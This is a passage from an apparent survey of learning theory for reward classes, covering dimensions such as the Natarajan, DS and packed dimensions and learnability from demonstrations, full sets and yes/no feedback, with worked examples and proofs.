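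Raman and colleagues therefore define two dimensions. The *Set Littlestone dimension* equals the optimal number of mistakes for deterministic learners and closely resembles L_set. The *Measure Shattering dimension* uses trees that branch on the learner's probability distribution instead of its answer. At scale γ, the learner must have at least a γ chance of a mistake on every branch. A randomised learner can learn a class, in both the realizable and agnostic settings, exactly when this dimension is finite for every γ > 0.

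The two kinds of learner can learn the same classes if the family of possible good sets has a finite *Helly number*. This is the smallest p such that every collection of these sets with no common member has a subcollection of at most p sets with no common member. It is finite when there are finitely many responses. In the example it is infinite, because any finite number of the sets share a member but all of them together do not.

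*Partial Feedback Online Learning* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite Helly number is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the good responses are all the numbers from some n upwards. The Helly number is again infinite, but randomness no longer helps, because the adversary can choose n so large that the learner will almost certainly draw a smaller number.

### Hidden sets of good responses

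Shao and colleagues mainly study learning from demonstrations alone, again for functions that give one response per prompt. In their realizable setting, the good responses to each prompt are the answers given by a fixed but unknown group of functions. If one function always answers 0 and another always answers 1, a demonstration of 0 does not rule out the second, because both may belong to the group. The learner must therefore track which groups are still possible.

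The *Partial-Feedback Littlestone dimension* depends on the number of rounds, T, and equals the smallest number of mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee. Such a learner can learn a class exactly when this dimension grows more slowly than T. For the functions sin(x + c) with unknown c, a single example leaves at most two possible values of c if every prompt has one correct answer. If the answers of several functions can be good, an adversary can force at least T/2 mistakes.

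For n functions, Shao and colleagues give a general mistake bound that is exponential in n, and a bound of n when there are only two responses. The weighted vote does better, making at most n − 1 mistakes with any number of responses, because treating each non-empty group of functions as a reward function gives a reward class of size 2^n − 1. For n = 10, the weighted vote makes at most 9 mistakes, compared with 637 in the general bound.

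Learning can fail with only two functions if the class does not describe the whole set of good responses. Suppose one function always answers 0, the other always answers 1, and one of them is always right. In each round, the adversary demonstrates the answer the learner considered less likely. At the end, it makes the answer the learner favoured less often the one that was always good. The other answer was good only in the rounds where the adversary demonstrated it. In the remaining rounds, which are at least half, the learner favoured that answer although it was bad. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner makes at least 250 mistakes on average, and the function that always gives the good answer makes none.

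### From sequences to random samples

Any mistake bound also gives a guarantee for independent prompts from a fixed distribution, through the same conversion as for the weighted vote. If the learner makes at most d mistakes on any sequence, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final error is at most

2(d ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 199 examples are enough. Every reward class with finite L_unknown is therefore learnable from demonstrations, and every class with finite L_set is learnable from full sets. Pour and colleagues derive both results, with an extra logarithmic term. This extends Joshi and colleagues' guarantee for good demonstrations from finite to infinite classes.

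The converse fails even for cutoffs on a line. If a cutoff can be any real number between 0 and 1, the adversary can keep asking about the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the cutoff and declare the learner wrong each time. There is always another number between any two, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is 1. Treating the two labels as responses, with exactly one good response per input, gives a reward class for which all three online dimensions are infinite. But 106 random examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, because inputs drawn from a fixed distribution cannot be moved closer and closer to the cutoff.

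Rounding the numbers makes the online bound finite. With 2^32 possible cutoffs, the Littlestone dimension is 32, and the conversion requires 1,072 examples for the same ε and δ, about ten times the direct bound of 106. Each further bit of precision adds about 28 examples to the converted bound but doesn't change the direct bound.

The gap comes from the adversary's choice of inputs, not from learning in sequence. *Online Set Learning from Precision and Recall Feedback* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that proposes a set of items in each round, then sees either a random item from its own set, with a label, or a random item from a fixed target set. In this setting, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension d is finite, even if its Littlestone dimension is infinite. When the target belongs to the class, the learner can keep its regret to at most order d log²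 T, for fixed δ, by always proposing the smallest set that contains every target item it has seen.

### Preference-based bandits

In a *preference-based bandit* problem, the learner chooses two responses in each round and sees a noisy comparison between them. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, analyse this problem for general reward classes under the Bradley–Terry model. Regret is the total amount by which the average reward of the two chosen responses falls short of the best possible reward. Their complexity measure, the *locally sensitive eluder dimension* d_σ, is roughly the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for each pair, some reward function nearly matches the true one on all earlier pairs but differs clearly on this one. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret over T rounds is at most of order √(d_σ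 T log N) + κ d_σ² log N, where N is a covering number of the class of losses and κ is about e^(2S) for rewards between −S and S. For linear rewards with n features, this bound becomes n√T + κn³, and the first term matches a known lower bound. They conclude that comparisons are statistically as efficient as direct observations of reward, but this holds only for very large T. With S = 5 and n = 10, the second term is about 22 million, and the first term is smaller than that until about five trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In their experiments, though, the algorithm had lower regret than most of its competitors over only 2,000 rounds.

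## Learning when all good responses are revealed

The learner sees the whole set of good responses to each training prompt and has to give one good response to a new prompt. A class with finite L_set is learnable, but so are cutoffs on a line, whose L_set is infinite. For independent prompts, a different dimension must therefore determine which classes are learnable. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues identified it in November 2026, assuming that no reward function in the class accepts more than ℓ responses to any prompt.

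### One good response per prompt

When ℓ = 1, each prompt has a single correct response, and the problem is ordinary *multiclass* classification, or choosing one label from several. The *Natarajan dimension*, which Balas Natarajan introduced in 1989, is the multiclass version of the VC dimension. It is the largest number of prompts that can each be assigned two candidate responses so that every way of choosing one candidate per prompt matches some function in the class. If the response space is finite, a class is learnable exactly when this dimension is finite. According to *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026), the dimension also determines the number of examples needed, up to a factor logarithmic in the number of responses, k.

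The Natarajan dimension can miss some of the difficulty. Suppose six functions give the following responses to two prompts:

(1, 2), (3, 2), (3, 4), (5, 4), (5, 6), (1, 6).

The correct response to the second prompt is 2 or 6 if the correct response to the first is 1, 2 or 4 if it is 3, and 4 or 6 if it is 5. Any two of these responses to the first prompt share only one possible response to the second, so the Natarajan dimension is 1. But a learner who knows the correct response to either prompt still has two possibilities for the other.

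The *DS dimension*, named after Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, counts such cases. A function's *pattern* on n prompts is the list of responses it gives to them. The DS dimension is the largest n for which some finite set of patterns contains, for each of its patterns and each prompt, another pattern that differs at that prompt only. The six functions have DS dimension 2.

In *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022), Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues proved that a multiclass hypothesis class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite, even with infinitely many responses. They also refuted an old conjecture that a finite Natarajan dimension is enough. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) recounts that their counterexample has Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension.

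### Why a set is not a label

This theory can't be applied in general by treating each set of good responses as a single label. In the earlier class, the good responses are always {1, 2} or {1, 3}, so answering 1 is always right. But the Natarajan dimension is infinite if each set counts as a label, because the two sets vary freely from prompt to prompt.

A dimension for this problem should count only choices that put the learner at risk of a mistake. A family of sets is *conflicting* if no response belongs to all of them. For example, the three sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are conflicting, although any two of them share a response and so do not conflict.

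A reward class *product-shatters* n prompts if one can assign each prompt a finite conflicting family so that, for every choice of one set from each family, some reward function in the class has exactly the chosen sets as its good responses. The *generalized Natarajan dimension* d is the largest number of prompts that the class product-shatters. For ℓ = 1 it equals the Natarajan dimension, because a family of single responses conflicts whenever two of them differ. The class with {1, 2} and {1, 3} has d = 0. If {2, 3} is also allowed and the three sets vary freely over infinitely many prompts, d is infinite.

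**Theorem** (Hanneke and colleagues). If the response space is finite, a reward class is learnable from full sets if and only if its generalized Natarajan dimension is finite.

### Opening hours and charging stations

Suppose a shop has at most r opening periods. The prompt is a time, and the response is "open" or "closed". At the moment a period starts or ends, both responses are good. This is a version of the paper's example of unions of intervals, with d = 2r.

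With r = 2, any four times can be product-shattered, because a pattern of "open" and "closed" on four times has at most two runs of "open", and two opening periods can cover them. Five times cannot be product-shattered. A conflicting family must contain both {open} and {closed}, because the only other set contains both responses. The class would therefore have to realise the pattern open, closed, open, closed, open, which takes three opening periods. The VC dimension of ordinary unions of r intervals is also 2r, so the extra good response at the boundaries does not change the dimension.

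In another example, the prompt is a position on a straight road, and a good response names the nearest of k charging stations, numbered from left to right. Halfway between two neighbouring stations, both are good. Here d = k − 1. The k − 1 positions halfway between neighbouring stations are product-shattered because moving the stations slightly can shift each midpoint left or right of its original, fixed position independently, making either neighbour the only nearest station to that position.

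No more positions are possible. At each position, the conflicting family contains two sets with different lowest station numbers, a < b, since otherwise all its sets would share that lowest number. The lowest number among the nearest stations never falls as one moves to the right. Some reward function has b as its lowest number at one position and the next position's a as its lowest number there, so b is at most that a. The a's therefore increase strictly from left to right, and the last b is larger than all of them. This gives one more distinct station number than there are positions, so k stations allow at most k − 1 positions.

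### Every conflict contains a small one

The theorem relies on a fact about small sets.

**Lemma.** If sets of size at most ℓ have no common member, then some ℓ + 1 or fewer of them have no common member.

We can prove this by taking any one of the sets and, for each of its at most ℓ members, picking a set that lacks that member. Together, these sets have no common member, and there are at most ℓ + 1 of them. This bound cannot be lowered in general. For ℓ = 2, any two of the sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} share a member, but all three do not. In online learning terms, the sets have Helly number at most ℓ + 1, even if the response space is infinite.

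The lemma implies that learning is impossible when d is infinite. Suppose a class product-shatters n equally likely prompts. By the lemma, each prompt's family can be cut down to at most ℓ + 1 conflicting sets. Choose one of them at random for each prompt. If the test prompt is not in the training data, the learner has no information about its set, and every response is missing from at least one candidate. Any answer is therefore wrong with probability at least 1/(ℓ + 1). If d is infinite, n can be made so much larger than the number of examples that the test prompt is almost always new. The worst-case expected error is therefore at least 1/(ℓ + 1), or a third for ℓ = 2, however many examples the learner gets.

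### The counting argument

To show that a finite d is enough, Hanneke and colleagues first consider a learner that knows a pool of n prompts in advance but not their good responses. The prompts come up one at a time, in any order. The learner answers each prompt and then sees all the good responses to it.

The new argument counts conflicts. Counting surviving functions, as the halving algorithm does, can give only the useless bound of n mistakes, because a class can have 2^n patterns on n prompts. A conflicting family is *minimal* if removing any set leaves the others with a common response. A *product* consists of some of the n prompts and a minimal conflicting family for each, such that every way of choosing one set from each family occurs in some surviving pattern. Let Φ be the number of products, including the empty product, which has no prompts.

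The class product-shatters the prompts in a product, so each product uses at most d prompts. If there are Γ minimal conflicting families in total, Φ starts at no more than (1 + nΓ)^d.

When a prompt x comes up, let Φ_A be the value that Φ would take if A were revealed as the set of good responses to x. For any minimal conflicting family A₁, …, A_r,

Φ_{A₁} + … + Φ_{A_r} ≤ (r − 1)Φ.

Once the set at x is known, all surviving patterns agree there, so no product can use x. The left side therefore counts only products without x, each at most r times. If a product is counted all r times, it survives whichever of the r sets is revealed, so adding the family A₁, …, A_r at x gives a larger product. This larger product is counted in Φ before the reveal but never on the left side. Together, the two products contribute r to the left side and 2(r − 1) to the right, which is at least r because r ≥ 2.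 Every other product contributes at most r − 1 to the left.

The learner now considers all sets A with Φ_A > ℓΦ/(ℓ + 1). All of these sets must share a response. Otherwise, by the lemma, some r ≤ ℓ + 1 of them would form a minimal conflicting family. Their values Φ_A would then sum to more than rℓΦ/(ℓ + 1), which is at least (r − 1)Φ, contradicting the inequality.

The learner gives the shared response, or any response if there are no such sets. If the answer turns out to be bad, the revealed set was not one of those that keep most of Φ, so Φ shrinks to at most ℓ/(ℓ + 1) of its value. The learner discards patterns only after a mistake. The true pattern always survives, so Φ never falls below 1, and the number of mistakes is at most

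d ln(1 + nΓ)/ln(1 + 1/ℓ).

In the class with {1, 2} and {1, 3}, nothing conflicts, so the only product is the empty one and Φ = 1. Revealing either set would leave Φ at 1, which is more than two thirds of its current value, so the learner answers 1, the response both sets share.

### From the pool to new prompts

The learner inserts a new test prompt at a random place among the m training prompts and runs the same rule up to that point. As with the one-inclusion graph, the expected error is at most the mistake bound divided by m + 1, the total number of prompts.

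Suppose there are three responses, at most two of them good on each prompt, and d = 5. The seven minimal conflicting families are the six pairs of disjoint sets and the family {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}. On a pool of 10,000 prompts, the rule makes at most 137 mistakes, so with 9,999 examples the expected error is at most 1.4%.

For a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, Hanneke and colleagues combine many such predictors by a vote. For fixed ℓ, the number of examples is then at most of order

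(d log((d + 1)(k + 1)/ε) + log(2/δ))/ε.

Any learner needs more than (d − 1)/(8(ℓ + 1)ε) examples when d is at least 2 and ε and δ are small, so the dependence on d/ε is tight up to logarithmic factors. The paper notes that a 2025 theory of cost-sensitive learning by Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues also implies which classes are learnable. The counting argument adds a bound that grows only logarithmically with k.

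The dependence on ℓ is much worse. The number of minimal conflicting families can be so large that the mistake bound grows like ℓ³ log k. This growth matters little for chess positions with three winning moves, but it makes the bound too large to be useful for the coding prompt, where ℓ would have to be at least the number of working programs.

### What yes/no answers cost

A learner that gets one yes/no answer per training prompt has less information than one that sees the full set of good responses, so it also cannot learn classes with infinite d. Hanneke and colleagues prove that it can still learn every class with finite d if the response space is finite.

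The proof uses the fact that the counting rule changes only after a mistake. A run on a known pool is therefore determined by where the mistakes occur and which sets are revealed there. Without seeing any set, the learner can go through all the possibilities and write down the answers each run would give, with the mistakes corrected. These answer lists form a finite collection F. For every reward function in the class, at least one list in F is good on the whole pool. For fixed ℓ, log |F| is of order d log²(nk).

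If the learner knows the pool, it can submit the most common answer among the remaining lists. A "no" eliminates every list that gives that answer, which is at least 1/k of those remaining, so the learner makes at most about k ln|F| mistakes.

In the usual setting, the test prompt arrives only after training, and F depends on it. The learner therefore submits a random response to each training prompt and records the result. When the test prompt arrives, it builds F for all the prompts together and goes through the recorded results in random order. At each prompt, it drops every list whose response to that prompt was submitted and rejected. This drops a list that is wrong on the prompt with probability 1/k and never drops a list that is always right. The expected error is at most k ln|F|/(m + 1), and the number of examples is of order kd log(1/δ)/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

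In the example with three responses and d = 5, about 14,000 full sets are enough to bring the bound on the expected error below 1%, compared with almost a million yes/no answers. The factor k accounts for only a threefold increase. The rest comes from the size of F, and a better proof might remove some of it.

The factor k itself is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose one prompt has 1,000 possible responses, exactly one of which is good, and the answers to all other prompts are known. One full set for that prompt reveals the answer. With yes/no feedback, a learner has to try 949 responses before its final guess to be right with probability 95%. If the prompt makes up 2% of the distribution, that takes about 47,000 examples on average, compared with 149 full-set examples for the same confidence. With infinitely many possible responses, one full set still reveals the answer, but no finite number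 of guesses is enough.

*PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) recounts that when each prompt has one good response, earlier bounds on the number of examples needed ranged from order d/ε to order kd/ε. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* reports that a variant called the *bandit DS dimension* now gives the right number up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm achieves this number by learning progressively shorter lists of candidate responses.

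### Infinitely many responses

Programs and essays can be arbitrarily long, so their response spaces are countably infinite. In such spaces, a finite d does not guarantee learnability even for ℓ = 1, and the DS dimension is the natural candidate to replace it. To extend the DS dimension to sets, let a pattern list the sets of good responses to n prompts, and take a finite collection of patterns. The extended dimension requires that, for every pattern in the collection and every choice of hidden prompt, the patterns that agree with it on the other n − 1 prompts have no good response in common at the hidden prompt.

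When ℓ = 1, the remaining patterns differ only at the hidden prompt, so each has a different good response there, and any answer is right for at most one of them. When ℓ is larger, 1,000 remaining patterns might have sets of good responses with no common member, even though 999 of those sets contain response 1. Answering 1 is then wrong for only one pattern. The extended dimension can therefore be infinite for a class that is easy to learn.

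Hanneke and colleagues construct such a class with ℓ = 2. Each of n prompts has a hidden bit. One good response to a prompt is its bit, and the other is a list of guesses for the bits of all n prompts. The prompts also have a hidden order, and each prompt's list is correct for that prompt and every earlier one. The class includes this construction for every n.

The last training prompt in the hidden order supplies a guess that is correct on all the others. The learner looks for a supplied guess that fits the whole sample and uses it for new prompts. The chance that some supplied guess with error above ε fits the sample is at most m(1 − ε)^(m−1), so 70 examples are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. But the extended DS dimension is infinite, because any prompt could be last in the order, and no other prompt's guess has to be correct on the last one. So even if the learner sees the sets for all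 the other prompts, the remaining prompt could have either bit.

The requirement of a conflict around every pattern can also be too strict. In another class with ℓ = 2, the good responses to a prompt are again its hidden bit and a long response. The long response now contains the bit and a number for each other prompt. For any two prompts i < j, the number for j at i is some u between 1 and n, and the number for i at j is u + 1 if both bits are 1 and u otherwise. All bits and all values of u are possible.

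This class is not learnable. To answer a new prompt, the learner needs its bit. The learner could infer that bit from the numbers at training prompts only by distinguishing u from u + 1, but it is not given u. If u is random, a number is informative only when it is 1 or n + 1, the ends of the range. For large n this almost never happens, so the learner's worst-case expected error is 1/2 at every sample size.

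The extended DS dimension of this class is nevertheless 1. For any finite collection of patterns on prompts i and j, let q be the largest number at i. Suppose a pattern with that number has both bits equal to 1, so the number at j is q + 1. If we hide the set at i, every remaining pattern has q + 1 at j. A remaining pattern with bit 0 at i would also need q + 1 at i, which is above the maximum. All the remaining patterns therefore have bit 1 at i, so they share response 1. Similar steps rule out the other three combinations of bits. A few patterns at the edge of the range thus prevent any finite collection from raising the dimension to 2, even though almost all the others are in conflict.

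### Counting disjoint conflicts

The *packed dimension* of Hanneke and colleagues measures how much of a collection is in conflict. Its definition uses a fixed number γ between 0 and 1/(ℓ + 1) and finite lists of patterns on n prompts, where a pattern may appear more than once. A *conflict block* at a prompt is a group of at most ℓ + 1 list entries that agree on all other prompts but have no common response at this one. The packed dimension p is the largest n for which some list has, at every prompt, disjoint conflict blocks that together cover at least a fraction γ of the list.

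This definition allows patterns without conflicts and excludes conflicts that involve too few patterns. In the example with 1,000 patterns, every block must include the single exception, so only one block can fit. With ℓ = 2, that block covers at most three patterns, or 0.3% of the total.

Any answer is wrong for at least one entry in each block. So if the target is a random entry of the list and the learner has not seen the test prompt, its error on that prompt is at least γ/(ℓ + 1). An infinite packed dimension therefore prevents learning.

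For the converse, suppose the learner sees the sets at all prompts but one. From the patterns that still fit, we remove blocks of at most ℓ + 1 patterns that share no response, until the remaining patterns do share one. Answering with that response is wrong only for removed patterns, so the best answer is wrong on no more of the list than the blocks cover. If the best answer had error above γ at more than p prompts, the blocks at those prompts would contradict the definition of p. The total error over n prompts is therefore at most p + γn.

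A minimax argument turns this into a single randomised learner that works for every target. With m examples, its expected error is at most

γ + p/(m + 1).

For ℓ = 2, γ = 0.2 and p = 10, the bound falls below 1/3 at 75 examples. Voting starts to help at this level, which is 1/(ℓ + 1). If less than 1/(ℓ + 1) of the votes go to bad responses, the rest are split among at most ℓ good ones. One of these gets more than 1/(ℓ + 1) of all votes, so the most popular response is good. Training the learner repeatedly on reweighted data can make the combined vote correct on the whole sample. A small part of the sample determines the vote, which limits overfitting.

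**Theorem** (Hanneke and colleagues). If the response space is countable, a reward class is learnable from full sets if and only if its packed dimension is finite.

The number of examples is at most of order (B/ε) log²(B/ε), where B = p + 1 + log(2/δ) and the constant depends on ℓ and γ. This bound does not depend on the number of responses.

The choice of γ affects the value of p but not whether it is finite. Consider the class with ℓ = 1 in which response 0 is correct at every prompt except at most one unknown prompt, where response 1 is correct. A conflict block at a prompt pairs the all-zero pattern with the pattern whose exception is at that prompt. For the blocks at each prompt to cover a fraction γ of the list, each of the n + 1 patterns must make up at least γ/2 of it, so n + 1 is at most 2/γ. The packed dimension is therefore 4 for γ = 0.4 and 19 for γ = 0.1.

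## Learning when only one good response is shown

The weighted vote learns every finite reward class from good demonstrations, but Joshi and colleagues left open which infinite classes are learnable this way. Hanneke and colleagues answered the question for the case where the demonstrator is always right and each reward function accepts at most ℓ responses to any prompt.

A learner has to find responses that several reward functions accept at once, because picking one function that fits the demonstrations is not enough, as in the earlier example with a strict and a lenient reward function. How hard this is depends on how freely these shared responses can vary from prompt to prompt.

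### The intersection class

Any set of at most ℓ + 1 reward functions from R defines a new reward function that accepts, at each prompt, only the responses that all of them accept. It is undefined at prompts where there are no such responses. The *intersection class* of R contains these new functions and their restrictions to fewer prompts. It includes R itself, because a single function counts as an intersection. As with partial concepts, the data come only from prompts where the target is defined.

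**Theorem** (Hanneke and colleagues). If the response space is countable, a reward class is learnable from demonstrations if and only if its intersection class is learnable from full sets.

The dimensions for full sets therefore also determine learnability from demonstrations when they are computed for the intersection class. This class must have a finite generalized Natarajan dimension if there are finitely many responses, and a finite packed dimension if there are infinitely many.

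Intersecting ℓ + 1 functions is enough because if a family of sets, each of size at most ℓ, has no common element, then some ℓ + 1 or fewer of those sets already have none. If these intersections are learnable from full sets, then intersections of any larger fixed number of functions are too.

The shop with at most r opening periods meets the condition. Its generalized Natarajan dimension is 2r, and intersections don't raise it. If several reward functions all accept "open" at two times and "closed" at a time in between, the two open times must lie in different opening periods under each function, because "closed" is bad in the interior of a period. A pattern that all the functions accept therefore has at most r runs of "open", so no intersection can produce the alternating pattern on 2r + 1 times that starts and ends with "open".

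One direction of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose some learner succeeds from demonstrations on R, and we want to learn an intersection g of h₁, …, h_s from full sets, where s ≤ ℓ + 1. We pass the learner one response from each full set. All of h₁, …, h_s accept this response, so the data are valid demonstrations for each h_i, and the learner's guarantee applies to each. An answer that is bad under g is bad under at least one h_i, so the error under g is at most the sum of the s errors. For ℓ = 2, a demonstration learner with error at most 1% with probability 99% gives a full-set learner for the intersections with error at most 3% with probability 97%.

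### Three responses and one exceptional function

Hanneke and colleagues give a class that fails this condition but is almost trivial to learn from other feedback. It has three responses and infinitely many prompts. Each ordinary reward function accepts response 1 and exactly one of responses 2 and 3 on every prompt, and the class includes every way of choosing between 2 and 3 across the prompts. One exceptional function accepts only responses 2 and 3 on every prompt.

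| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good under one ordinary function | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Good under the exceptional function | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Demonstrations that fit both | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A single full set shows whether response 1 is good, and so does a single yes/no answer if the learner submits response 1. After that, the learner makes no mistakes if it answers 1 on every prompt when the true function is ordinary and 2 on every prompt when it is exceptional. The generalized Natarajan dimension of the class is 1. The sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} conflict on any single prompt, but they cannot vary independently on two prompts because {2, 3} appears either on every prompt or on none.

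If the demonstrator never shows response 1, the demonstrations look the same whether the true function is ordinary or exceptional. To show that every learner fails, we choose the exceptional function with probability 1/3 and an ordinary one otherwise. For each prompt, a fair coin flip selects response 2 or 3. These selections determine the ordinary function, and the demonstrator shows the selected responses whichever function is true.

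On a prompt outside the training data, response 1 is bad if the true function is exceptional, which has probability 1/3. Response 2 is bad if the true function is ordinary and the coin selected 3, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Response 3 is also bad with probability 1/3. With 100,000 equally likely prompts and 1,000 demonstrations, any learner is therefore wrong about 33% of the time on average. For any larger number of demonstrations, adding enough prompts keeps the error near a third.

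The intersection class has the same difficulty. Intersecting an ordinary function with the exceptional one leaves either response 2 alone or response 3 alone at each prompt, and every pattern across prompts is possible. The class therefore has infinite generalized Natarajan dimension.

This failure depends on how the demonstrator chooses among the good responses. If the choice were uniform, ten demonstrations under an ordinary function would all omit response 1 with probability only 1/1,024, so ten demonstrations would nearly settle the question. But the definition of learnability also covers demonstrators who never show response 1.

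Binary classification has an older version of this problem, in which the learner sees only inputs with label 1. For inputs with d yes/no features, *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) gives the condition for learning a class from a number of positive examples polynomial in d. The condition is that the set of all intersections of members of the class has VC dimension polynomial in d.

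In the plane, intersecting rectangles gives only rectangles, but intersecting half-planes gives convex polygons, which have infinite VC dimension, so positive examples alone are enough to learn rectangles but not half-planes. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) uses a similar argument to prove that finite VC dimension of the intersections is necessary, applying one learner's guarantee to each function in an intersection and adding up the failures. Valiant's original model also let the learner query whether inputs of its choice were positive. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* shows that this model lies strictly between PAC learning and learning from positive examples alone.

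### Keeping candidates that rarely conflict

The harder direction of the theorem requires a learner that succeeds from demonstrations whenever the intersection class is learnable from full sets. With finitely many responses, the learner of Hanneke and colleagues works as follows:

1. Put the N − 1 training prompts and the test prompt into one pool. Choose half of the pool at random from the training prompts, and use only the demonstrations on this half.
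2. Build a finite collection F of answer lists for the whole pool, so that for every function in the intersection class, some list is good wherever that function is defined. This is the collection from the proof for yes/no answers, applied to the intersection class, and building it requires only the prompts.
3. Keep a reward function h in R as a candidate if it passes two tests. It must accept every demonstration on the chosen half. In addition, every list in F that is good under h on that half must be bad under h on at most a small fraction α of the pool.
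4. Answer with a randomised policy whose average error on the other half is small under every candidate.

The second test in step 3 removes functions for which the randomly chosen half is a misleading sample, and it rarely removes the true reward function. If a list is bad under the true function on more than a fraction α of the pool, the probability that it is good on the whole chosen half is at most e^(−αN/2). If F contains B lists, setting α = 2(ln B + ln N)/N makes this bound 1/(BN). By a union bound over all B lists, the true function fails the test with probability at most 1/N.

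The tests also ensure that any ℓ + 1 candidates rarely conflict, meaning that they share no response at only a few prompts. These candidates all accept the demonstrations on the chosen half, so they share a response at every prompt there. By the construction of F, some list gives a shared response wherever one exists. This list is good under all of these candidates on the chosen half, so by the second test it is bad under each of them on at most αN prompts of the pool. Wherever the candidates share no response, the list is bad under at least one of them. They therefore conflict on at most (ℓ + 1)αN prompts, which is at most a fraction θ = 2(ℓ + 1)α of the other half.

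### Where the ℓ-th root enters

There may be infinitely many candidates, so knowing that small groups rarely conflict does not immediately give a good answer. Hanneke and colleagues treat step 4 as a game in which an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the candidates and the learner answers the prompts.

For a fixed prompt, let ν be the probability that the learner's best response is bad under a candidate drawn from the opponent's distribution. Every response is then bad with probability at least ν. Suppose we draw ℓ + 1 candidates independently. At most ℓ responses are good under the first candidate, so we can assign each of them a different one of the other ℓ candidates. Each response is bad under its assigned candidate with probability at least ν, independently of the others. So with probability at least ν^ℓ, no response is good under all ℓ + 1 candidates.

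For example, if the candidates' accepted sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, each equally likely, then ν = 1/3. Three draws conflict only when all three sets appear, which has probability 6/27, or about 22%. The general bound guarantees a probability of at least ν² = 1/9, or about 11%.

Since conflicts occur on at most a fraction θ of the prompts in the other half, the average of ν^ℓ over these prompts is at most θ. The average of ν is then at most θ^(1/ℓ), so the learner can reply to any distribution the opponent chooses with average error at most θ^(1/ℓ). By the minimax theorem, a single randomised policy achieves this bound under every candidate. The true reward function is almost always a candidate, and the test prompt is equally likely to be any prompt in the other half, so the policy's expected test error is at most θ^(1/ℓ) + 1/N.

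To bring this error down to about ε, the learner has to reduce θ to about ε^ℓ. For 10% error, at most 1% of prompts may have conflicts when ℓ = 2, and at most one in 100,000 when ℓ = 5. The fraction θ shrinks like 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, so N has to grow like 1/ε^ℓ. Repeating the procedure on independent blocks of data and giving the most probable response under the average policy turns the bound on expected error into a high-probability guarantee. With k possible responses and an intersection class of generalized Natarajan dimension d, the number of demonstrations is at most of order

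((d + 1)/ε^ℓ) log²((d + 2)(k + 1)/ε) log(2/δ),

with a constant that depends on ℓ.

With infinitely many responses, a finite collection F may not exist. Suppose each reward function accepts only its own fixed response on every prompt. Any answer list is then good under at most one function, so no finite collection covers all of them. Hanneke and colleagues instead build a separate collection for each candidate. They show that a short list of prompts from the pool, with responses that are good under an intersection, is enough to reconstruct answers that are good wherever that intersection is defined.

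Each set in such a description is a subset of the good responses under every function in the intersection. A candidate's collection contains the answers reconstructed from all short descriptions that use subsets of its good sets, so any ℓ + 1 candidates share the list used in the proof. A set of ℓ responses has 2^ℓ − 1 non-empty subsets, so the collections stay small however many responses exist. The resulting number of demonstrations is of order (p + 1)/ε^ℓ, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the packed dimension of the intersection class.

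If the extended DS dimension of the intersection class is finite, R is learnable from demonstrations, although this dimension can give the wrong answer for full sets. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether the converse holds when there are infinitely many responses.

### A grid with a hidden row and column

For ℓ ≥ 2, no learner can avoid the factor 1/ε^ℓ in general. For ℓ = 2, the class that shows this has two responses, and its prompts are the cells of an infinite grid. Each cell has a *default* response, which is always good. A response that isn't the default is also good, except that response 1 is bad in one hidden column and response 2 is bad in one hidden row. The defaults can form any pattern on a finite part of the grid. The demonstrator always shows the default.

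| | Column 1 | Column 2 (hidden) | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | shows 1, both good | shows 2, only 2 good | shows 1, both good |
| Row 2 | shows 2, both good | shows 1, both good | shows 1, both good |
| Row 3 (hidden) | shows 1, only 1 good | shows 1, only 1 good | shows 2, both good |

Suppose the prompts come uniformly from an n × n part of the grid, fair coin flips determine the defaults, and the hidden column and row are random. The demonstrations then give no information about the hidden column and row. On a cell outside the training data, the learner misses the default half the time, and each miss is bad with probability 1/n. Its average error on such cells is therefore 1/(2n).

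To do much better, the learner has to see most of the n² cells. With n = 100, a learner with 2,500 demonstrations has seen at most a quarter of the cells, so its average error is at least 0.375%. With n = 1,000, 250,000 demonstrations leave an average error of at least 0.0375%. Reducing the error tenfold thus takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

The construction also shows why the upper bound has to take a root. On an unseen cell with n = 100, the best response is bad with probability 0.5%. Three reward functions that fit the data conflict there with probability at most 9/n², or 0.09%, because they conflict only if together they rule out both responses. The error can therefore be much larger than the probability of a conflict.

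The class is still learnable from demonstrations, since its intersection class has generalized Natarajan dimension 9. Consider three functions with the same defaults, whose hidden lines are column 1 and row 1, column 2 and row 2, and column 3 and row 3. Their intersection contains only the default response in each cell of the 3 × 3 grid formed by these lines. The defaults can form any pattern, so these nine cells are product-shattered. No larger set can be product-shattered, because three functions can rule out response 1 in only three columns and response 2 in only three rows.

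With full sets, the learner can identify the hidden column from any training set that lacks response 1. It answers 1 by default and switches to response 2 in the hidden column once it has seen such a set. On training prompts, it uses a response it knows to be good. Its error can exceed ε in two ways. Response 1 may be bad on more than a fraction ε of prompts even though no training set lacks it, or the cell where the hidden lines cross may have probability above ε and be missing from the training data. Each event has probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so ln(2/δ)/ε full sets are enough. The same number of yes/no answers is enough if the learner always submits response 1.

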